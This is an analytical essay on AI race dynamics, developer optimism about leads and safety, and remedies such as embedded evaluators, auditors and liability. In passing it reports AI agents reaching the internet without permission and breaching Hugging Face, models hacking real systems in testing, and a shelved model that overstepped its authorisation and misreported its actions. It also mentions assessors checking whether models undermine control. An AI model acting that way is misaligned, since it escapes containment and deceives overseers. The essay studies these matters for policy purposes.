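OpenAI also had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's later technical report, a team inside OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission about two months before the breach. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened (Fortune, 2026). The company conceded that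 "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Like the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld, these were good pieces of evidence that people explained away or didn't follow up. But investigators who start from a breach will find the alert that somebody dismissed. If one alert in 500 is serious, a person who dismisses all of them is right 99.8 percent of the time. To judge whether OpenAI's staff were too relaxed, one would need to know how many similar alerts they received that summer and what became of the rest.

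Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the episode, that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. These disclosures make it harder to attribute the episode to one company's carelessness. Several labs may therefore have shared the same mistaken confidence in their test environments.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was pausing some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue. In Tan's model, a developer that believes its precautions are better than a rival's has a reason to deploy early. Anthropic may have been right about its safety measures, but both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a strong reason to sound confident.

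The other clear case is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI decided not to release. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to release it in October, until its researchers raised concerns. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. These tested whether it did only what it was authorised to do and whether it reported its actions accurately. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) notes that OpenAI had earlier called Astra state of the art in several fields, including software engineering and science.

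The company's new model was more capable but in some respects less safe, so anyone who expected capability and safety to improve together was wrong. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this expectation is what makes a developer that overrates its technical lead optimistic about safety. But a planned release date isn't a forecast, because a company can reasonably schedule a launch that it thinks has a 70 percent chance of passing its tests. About three in ten such launches will then not go ahead as planned.

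OpenAI's response is also evidence against the most pessimistic view of developers. The overconfident lab in Heidhues and colleagues' model blames everything except itself for bad results, but OpenAI gave up a product launch because of such results. But OpenAI made this decision two months after the Hugging Face incident, when a company that overreacts to news would have been most cautious, so it is weak evidence about how OpenAI behaves after a year without such incidents.

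### Judging one's own speed

The best measurement of an error in self-assessment comes from a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, but it increased the time by 19 percent. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut the time by 20 percent.

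For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it but took 119. Even after doing the work, they believed AI had saved them about 20 minutes, close to the 24 they had expected.

METR began a second round of its trial in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported that programmers from the first round now took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 percent less, although neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The original belief that AI saved programmers time was wrong when METR first tested it, but it may since have become true because the tools improved.

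These programmers didn't work for AI labs, and they overrated a tool rather than a lead over rivals. If every lab overrates how much AI speeds up its own research but assumes its rivals get the same speed-up, the errors cancel out when it compares itself with them. The errors become lead optimism only if a lab counts its own speed-up and forgets that its rivals have the same tools. Greenwood and Hanson found this kind of neglect of competitors among shipping companies.

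Forecasters have often made the opposite error and underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with strong records on other subjects gave it a 2.3 percent chance. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

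Underestimating AI progress can be a form of optimism about safety. A developer that expects slow progress will think it has plenty of time to improve its safeguards and that today's test environment will contain next year's models. Forecasts that underestimate progress therefore shouldn't be counted as evidence that people in the field are too gloomy, even though they look pessimistic in a forecasting tournament.

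### People and language models in a simulated race

Company statements come from a few people who have a lot to gain from being believed. An experiment can use hundreds of people and fix the true risk in advance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a July 2026 experiment of this kind, in which paired participants chose between slow, safe moves and fast, unsafe ones.

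A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize but, unlike the loser, might lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk for the winner's group (10, 60 or 90 percent) times the share of their moves that had been unsafe.

Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no clear difference, and groups with a 10 percent maximum didn't differ reliably from the others either, once the researchers accounted for earlier events in each race. The opponent's last move mattered much more. The odds that a player would choose an unsafe move were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence that falling behind led to more unsafe moves is weaker.

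A reader might conclude that the players underestimated the danger. The payoffs suggest caution. They appear in Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, who rebuilt the game for language models. Take a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, against an opponent who always plays safe:

- A player who also plays safe every time earns 9 points from the rounds and half of the 100-point prize, for a total of 59.
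- A player who makes one unsafe move earns 10.4 points and wins the whole prize, with a 10 percent chance of losing it all. That is worth about 99 on average.

Even in the most dangerous version, a player who knew every number would make an unsafe move against this opponent, so unsafe play does not by itself show that a player is optimistic.

The lack of any difference between 60 and 90 percent is harder to explain with correct beliefs. If both players make only unsafe moves in a nine-round race, each can expect about 27 points at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. People who understood this should have played differently in the two groups. They may have misjudged the risk, or paid it little attention while they watched their opponent. Random choices could also explain the result. In the researchers' model of how strategies spread, the version that fitted the data best had players who copied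 success only weakly and often switched strategy at random.

In the August 2026 study, Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game and added races with up to five players. The models had no common strategy. Two models that made unsafe moves about equally often could react quite differently to the level of risk, an opponent's last move or being ahead. Adding players didn't change behaviour steadily in one direction.

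Before interpreting any choices, the researchers checked whether the models understood the game. Models that could recite the rules well were sometimes poor at keeping track of the race or calculating an expected payoff. A player that loses track of the score has a false belief about its lead, but that belief is not consistently biased in its own favour. Giving a model the correct arithmetic could also change its next move, even though the rules stayed the same.

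These findings are exploratory and hold only for the models and prompts tested, so they cannot replace evidence about people who run labs. The method is more useful than the results. Because the game's software tracks the true score and the true risk, an experimenter can ask players what they believe before each move and measure the error directly. Asking human players the same questions would separate lead optimism from safety optimism far better than recording only their moves.

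### Racing with correct beliefs

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that developers could believe their own warnings of catastrophe and still invest billions, because firms in a crowded race keep going even when reaching AGI would, on average, be bad for them.

An invented example, simpler than their model, shows why. Suppose four equal firms are racing, the winner gains 10, and there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that costs every firm 80, even those that have dropped out. A firm that drops out can expect −16, because the others will keep racing and the danger stays the same. A firm that stays in faces the same expected loss but has a one in four chance of winning a prize worth 8 on average, so it can expect −14 and has reason to stay. All four would prefer that nobody raced, which would be worth 0 to each.

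The firms in this example know the true odds and would have good reason to ask for regulation. An article from the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to match their rivals. A public call for a slowdown is therefore consistent with self-interest and correct beliefs, and doesn't show that a firm is unusually worried about the danger.

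Other models reach the same result in different ways. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss, and finds that a larger disaster makes this region bigger. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, racing can still occur when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology. Gan divides the pressure to race into impatience, the harm a firm does to others, and the contest for first place, none of which is a mistake.

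Developers may also judge the danger correctly but misjudge the game they are in. Mowshowitz quotes Samuel Hammond, who says that the American companies closest to automating AI research feel locked in a prisoner's dilemma. He also quotes Geoffrey Irving, who denies that they are in one, since a lab that stopped would make it easier for others to stop. If Irving is right, labs are racing because of a false belief about how their rivals would respond if one of them stopped. This is neither lead optimism nor safety optimism. It is closer to the mistake of the level-1 Birch, which launched because it expected Alder to be careless.

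### Data that could separate the explanations

Observing what would make firms leave a race might settle why they are in it, which observing the race alone cannot do. Suppose that, in the four-firm example, three firms verifiably stop and the remaining firm would still run a 20 percent risk if it continued alone. Three kinds of firm could all have been racing, for different reasons.

| Kind of firm | What it expects from continuing alone | Would it continue? | Would proof of the 20 percent risk change its mind? |
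|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the risk and minds a disaster at its full cost of 80 | −8 | No | It already knows |
| Believes the risk is 5 percent | 5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Knows the risk but minds a disaster at only 20 | 4 | Yes | No |

Fear of losing explains only the first firm's behavior. The second and third would act the same way until someone showed them good evidence of the danger, and only the optimist would then change course.

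The closest real case to the example in 2026 was OpenAI's decision to pause some of its work while Anthropic continued. None of the firms in the example would have stopped while its rivals raced, so something outside the example must have changed. OpenAI may have sharply raised its estimate of the danger, or thought that a short pause would barely set it back. Fortune reported a two-week halt in new training. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have spoiled the sale. The pause fits all of these explanations, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI believed before the incident.

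Private forecasts would be better evidence if labs recorded them before knowing the results. Suppose a lab gives each of 20 safety tests a 10 percent chance of finding a serious problem, and six of them find one. If the forecasts were right and the tests independent, six or more tests would find a problem only about 1 percent of the time. This result would be weaker evidence of optimism if all 20 tests were on the same model, since one hidden flaw could cause several failures. A lab could also record how long it expects rivals to take to match each new system. If it regularly predicts nine months and they take five, it is overestimating its lead.

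Neither record would measure what a lab believes about a disaster that would end the race. A lab could be well calibrated about its tests but very wrong about what would happen if a dangerous system passed them.

The remaining difficulty is that developers tailor what they say to their audience. A company raising money wants to seem far ahead, but when it asks for export controls or subsidies, it may want officials to think that China is close behind. Detecting this requires comparing what the company tells different audiences. If its internal planning documents and public statements give the same lead, the company probably believes the figure, whether or not it is right. If the public figure is consistently larger, the company is exaggerating its lead in public.

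The documents that AI companies file before their expected share sales could provide evidence of how large they believe their lead is, because companies can be sued for misleading investors and so have a reason not to exaggerate. These filings are less useful as evidence of beliefs about safety, since lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk and seldom give probabilities. Those would have to come from internal forecasts, and the labs currently publish very few. Outside assessors with access to a lab could collect its forecasts without making them public.

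## What happens when beliefs are corrected

An outside assessor who finds that a lab has misjudged its lead or its safety can tell the lab, its rivals or the public. The news will change how the labs race, but it won't always make the race safer.

### Learning who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues solve three versions of the one-shot race. In the first, teams know nobody's capability. In the second, with private information, each team knows only its own. In the third, with public information, each team knows everyone's.

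With private information, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1 (full safety). With public information, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters, and the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1. When enmity is 1, the leader can give up only as much performance as its lead, because otherwise a rival that took no precautions would overtake it.

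The table applies their formulas to two teams, where μ is again the highest possible capability.

| Enmity | μ | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, safety is highest when teams know nothing. A team that knows nothing has to consider that it might win without cutting safety, in which case cutting it would only spoil the victory. A team that knows it is weak has less reason to worry about this. Strong teams don't make up for the recklessness of weak teams, because they have to compete with them. In the first row, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.5, the same level every team would choose if it knew nothing.

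Private information is most dangerous when both teams are weak, since otherwise a stronger and more careful team wins. Public information is dangerous when the teams are closely matched. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are closely matched, so public information eventually becomes riskier.

### When small leads decide the race

In the two-state race of Emery-Xu and colleagues, luck can also decide the winner. A state's chance of winning is

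1 / (1 + exp(−decisiveness × lead in performance)).

If decisiveness is 0, the race is a coin toss. As decisiveness grows, the better performer becomes certain to win. The analysis covers the same three information cases and assumes that both states know the range of possible capabilities, the enmity and the decisiveness.

Ignorance is again at least as safe as private information. Whether public information is safer than private information depends on decisiveness. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness is above about 6 and safer when it is below that.

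Learning about capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how far apart the states are. With enmity at 1, capabilities between 0 and 1, and decisiveness at 10, states that know nothing about capabilities face a 42 percent risk in the model. The risk rises to 80 percent if they learn that they are equally capable and to 58 percent if they learn that one is half a unit ahead, but falls to 18 percent if one is a full unit ahead. When luck matters more, close rivals gain less from cutting safety and quickly become more careful. States that know only their own weakness respond more slowly, so public information becomes safer than private information.

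These figures assume that only the winner's precautions matter. If both states test dangerous versions along the way, each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. In the example, if both states' precautions counted equally, states that know nothing would halve their safety levels, and the risk would rise from 42 to 71 percent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with four historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, which showed the United States that the race was close, and it sped up its satellite programme. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it. The other two cases are the missile gap and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states that know they are far behind don't try to catch up.

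The four cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. Sputnik and the missile gap involved the same two countries in the same years, so it is hard to say that public information drove one race and private information the other. South Africa's secrecy may also have mattered less than the fact that few countries would have wanted to race against it.

States can also be wrong about decisiveness. Two states that know they are equally capable, with an enmity of 1, choose a safety level of 2 divided by the decisiveness they perceive. If decisiveness is really 3 but both believe it is 10, the risk is 80 percent instead of 33 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could have this effect. Convincing developers that a small lead does less to decide the race than they think would lower the risk without revealing anyone's capability.

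### Correcting developers who start out biased

Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues compare ignorance with knowledge, whereas an optimist starts with a false belief. In the one-shot race between teams with both kinds of optimism, the risk is 59 percent. Correcting only their lead optimism raises it to 75 percent, correcting only their safety optimism lowers it to 34 percent, and correcting both lowers it to 50 percent. Someone able to correct both should correct safety optimism first, because the risk then never rises above 59 percent.

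Lead optimism can matter much more when rivals think they know the gap. If two evenly matched states have an enmity of 1 and a decisiveness of 10, and each is sure that it is 0.2 ahead and that the other is mistaken, both are careful and the risk is 16 percent. When they learn the truth, the risk rises to 80 percent. If each believed it was 0.2 behind, the risk would start at 89 percent, and learning the truth would lower it to 80 percent. The case for telling rivals where they stand is therefore stronger when they are alarmed, as the Americans were during the missile gap, than when they are confident.

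There is still good reason to correct lead optimism if the rivals have a treaty to sign, because optimists may reject terms that would suit both sides. Information about capability also helps sustain an agreement, since secrecy made pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Publishing capabilities before an agreement exists could bring the danger of a close race without helping to sustain an agreement.

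### Warnings that look like manipulation

Correcting optimism about safety usually lowers the risk, but the optimist's competitors often have the best evidence of danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* studies two labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

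A lab has a reason to exaggerate the danger to its rivals. Suppose that in the one-shot race with an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, one team convinces its rival that the danger at every safety level is a quarter greater than it is and that both teams believe this. The rival raises its safety level from 0.5 to 0.7. The deceiver raises its own only to 0.62, wins 57 percent of the time, and increases its payoff from 0.25 to 0.36. The rival's payoff also rises, to 0.30, because the race is safer. Although the lie harms neither team in this race, it gives every lab a reason to distrust later warnings.

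An example shows how much distrust can weaken good evidence. A hypothetical lab thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new kind of system is dangerous. Its rival then announces an alarm from a test that flags 80 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones.

| What the lab thinks of the announcement | Chance of danger it should then perceive |
|---|---|
| The rival reports honestly | 67% |
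| There is a 30% chance that the rival would announce an alarm whatever it found | 37% |
| The rival ran five independent tests and would publish any alarm | 38% |
| As in the second row, but the lab repeats the test and also gets an alarm | 82% |

A lab that acts only when it thinks danger is more likely than not would ignore the warning in the second and third rows, even if it had no bias. A safety optimist that initially put the chance of danger at 10 percent would raise it to only 21 percent in the second row, and to only 47 percent even if it trusted its rival completely.

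The early-warning model has two main results. The first is a "hysteresis trap", in which labs fear losing their place in the race and so set their risk threshold for acting too high for any warning to reach. Even compelling evidence then does not lead to joint action. The second is that a lab can undermine trust in whatever the labs share if it discloses evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it independently, as in the last row of the table.

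A lab could also make a warning credible by giving something up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a related problem, in which a state about to gain a decisive advantage from AI wants to convince a rival that it won't abuse that advantage. The state can accept a loss immediately or arrange to suffer one later if it breaks its word. A lab giving a warning could most naturally do this by delaying its own work. Exaggerating was worth 0.11 to the deceiver in the one-shot race, so a lab that gave up more than that would show that it had nothing to gain from lying. But correcting a real safety optimist, with m = 0.8, was worth only about 0.06 to the optimist's rival. An honest lab might therefore lose more by proving its warning than it would gain from being believed, unless it cared about the disaster beyond the effect on its own payoff.

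An accident would be harder to dismiss as a rival's trick. Tan nevertheless expects a "warning shot", meaning a limited disaster, to change little by itself. It might even speed up the race if it convinces players that a disaster would be worse than they thought. In the earlier example, a player gives itself an 80 percent chance of safe deployment and its rival 75 percent. Doubling the disaster loss from 100 to 200 lowers the prize needed for that player to deploy from 6.25 to zero, because it thinks the world is safer if it deploys first. A useful warning therefore has to show developers that their own precautions could fail. If the accident left the disaster loss at 100 but lowered both estimates by 20 percentage points, the necessary prize would rise to 8.3.

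Correcting beliefs about the danger could also do harm outside the race by making war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will underestimate the risk of losing control of it, but will also be less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it. Evidence that superintelligence is dangerous tends to be evidence that it is powerful too, so a government that takes this evidence seriously might conclude that the main threat is its rival's programme.

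### Embedded assessors and the Accord's auditors

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. The White House launched its Accord on Super Intelligence the same month. The accord reflects what *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes as a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. These arrangements could correct different beliefs.

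| Arrangement | Belief it could correct | Who learns the findings | Why a rival might doubt them |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How dangerous the models are and how fast AI is speeding up research | Anthropic, and the public with redactions | Much of the evidence is missing |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Whether its safety tests and monitoring work | OpenAI, and the public through reports | The access is limited |
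| Auditors under the Accord | Whether a company's controls work | Probably company boards first | Each company hires its own auditor |

Anthropic announced METR's access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR sees more than Anthropic publishes, and it publishes its conclusions. Six METR employees work on Anthropic's premises with company equipment, and Anthropic can require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

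METR's first findings from this access came in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had no obvious reason to want the second finding, so a rival should believe the review more readily than pure praise.

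However, the evaluators explain in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, though they could share their main conclusions about risk freely. The company's stated aim was to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The same data can show both how dangerous a lab's systems are and how far ahead it is, so withholding it is sensible if public information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. But this also prevents rivals from checking the evidence, and in the early-warning model a warning is credible because rivals can check it.

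An assessor that works in several labs might get around this. METR is also one of OpenAI's assessors, so it could in principle tell one lab that another's warning is sound without passing on the evidence. A lab that trusts METR with its own secrets has some reason to believe what METR tells it. But METR would need both labs' permission, and an error in its methods would mislead both labs.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent enough for this, arguing that it has close social ties to people at AI companies and too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR discloses the social ties. They are a bigger problem for convincing a competitor or a foreign government than for correcting Anthropic's own beliefs, since people tend to listen to colleagues they respect.

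OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control of them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access seems much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

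Even so, this work addresses OpenAI's mistake of overrating its own containment before the Hugging Face breach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model could not have caught that problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right helps outsiders, including rivals, judge how much to trust a reassuring result, because Apollo could tell them which systems it never saw.

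The Accord's auditors are the least developed of the three. On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four goals in the Accord, which is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Standards of control and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). An auditor could tell a board that its managers are too optimistic about a safeguard, much as NASA's engineers could have told the officials who approved the Challenger launch. But it would struggle to correct a belief about the lead, because it sees only one company's systems.

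Correcting optimistic beliefs does not remove the incentive to race. In Gan's model, audits do not slow the race, and a lab that learns the true danger may still decide that it can't stop alone.

### Remedies that work on optimists as they are

Governments could also change what developers have to do or pay, whatever the developers believe. For example, Tan thinks a warning shot would help if it led to liability. If whoever causes a disaster had to pay an extra 50, players who put the chance of safe deployment at 80 percent would deploy only for a prize of at least 25, up from 12.5.

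Optimists respond less to liability because they expect to pay less often. If the same players put the chance of safe deployment at 90 percent, liability would raise the necessary prize only from 11.1 to 16.7. Doubling the payment to 100 would raise it to 22.2 and offset most of the effect of their optimism. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and after a sufficiently large disaster there may be nobody to collect. Compulsory insurance would work better for smaller disasters, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk. Safety optimists would have to pay it in advance, even though they would consider it too high.

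Optimists have less reason to oppose a common rule. Suppose a regulator required both teams in the one-shot race to choose a safety level of 0.8. The table shows what each kind of team would expect when enmity is 1.

| Both teams' beliefs | Expected payoff without the rule | Expected payoff with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Lead optimism (b = 0.1) | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Safety optimism (m = 0.8) | 0.20 | 0.42 |

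Every team expects to gain, because the rule also restrains its rival. Lead optimists gain the least, since they were already fairly careful. But the rule lets them keep the victory they expect, whereas a treaty that divides the prize would make them give up part of it. Lead optimists who would refuse the treaty might therefore accept the rule. However, the model leaves out the direct cost of safety work, much of which a safety optimist would consider wasted.

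Developers can also commit in advance to stop if their tests give a certain result. Suppose a lab promises to pause if at least four of 20 independent safety tests find a serious problem. If it thinks each test has a 10 percent chance of finding one, it puts the chance of having to pause at 13 percent. If the true chance for each test is 30 percent, the chance of a pause is 89 percent. An optimistic lab will readily make this promise because it thinks a pause is unlikely, and the promise will take effect without anyone first having to convince the lab that it was too optimistic.

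The lab will probably want to reinterpret the promise once the tests start to fail. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold shows how much room for interpretation there can be, even when both sides agree that the immediate risk is low. A threshold therefore needs to refer to results an outsider can count, and someone other than the lab has to decide whether it has been crossed. The Accord's auditors could count them, but the agreement is nonbinding, so they could not make a company pause.
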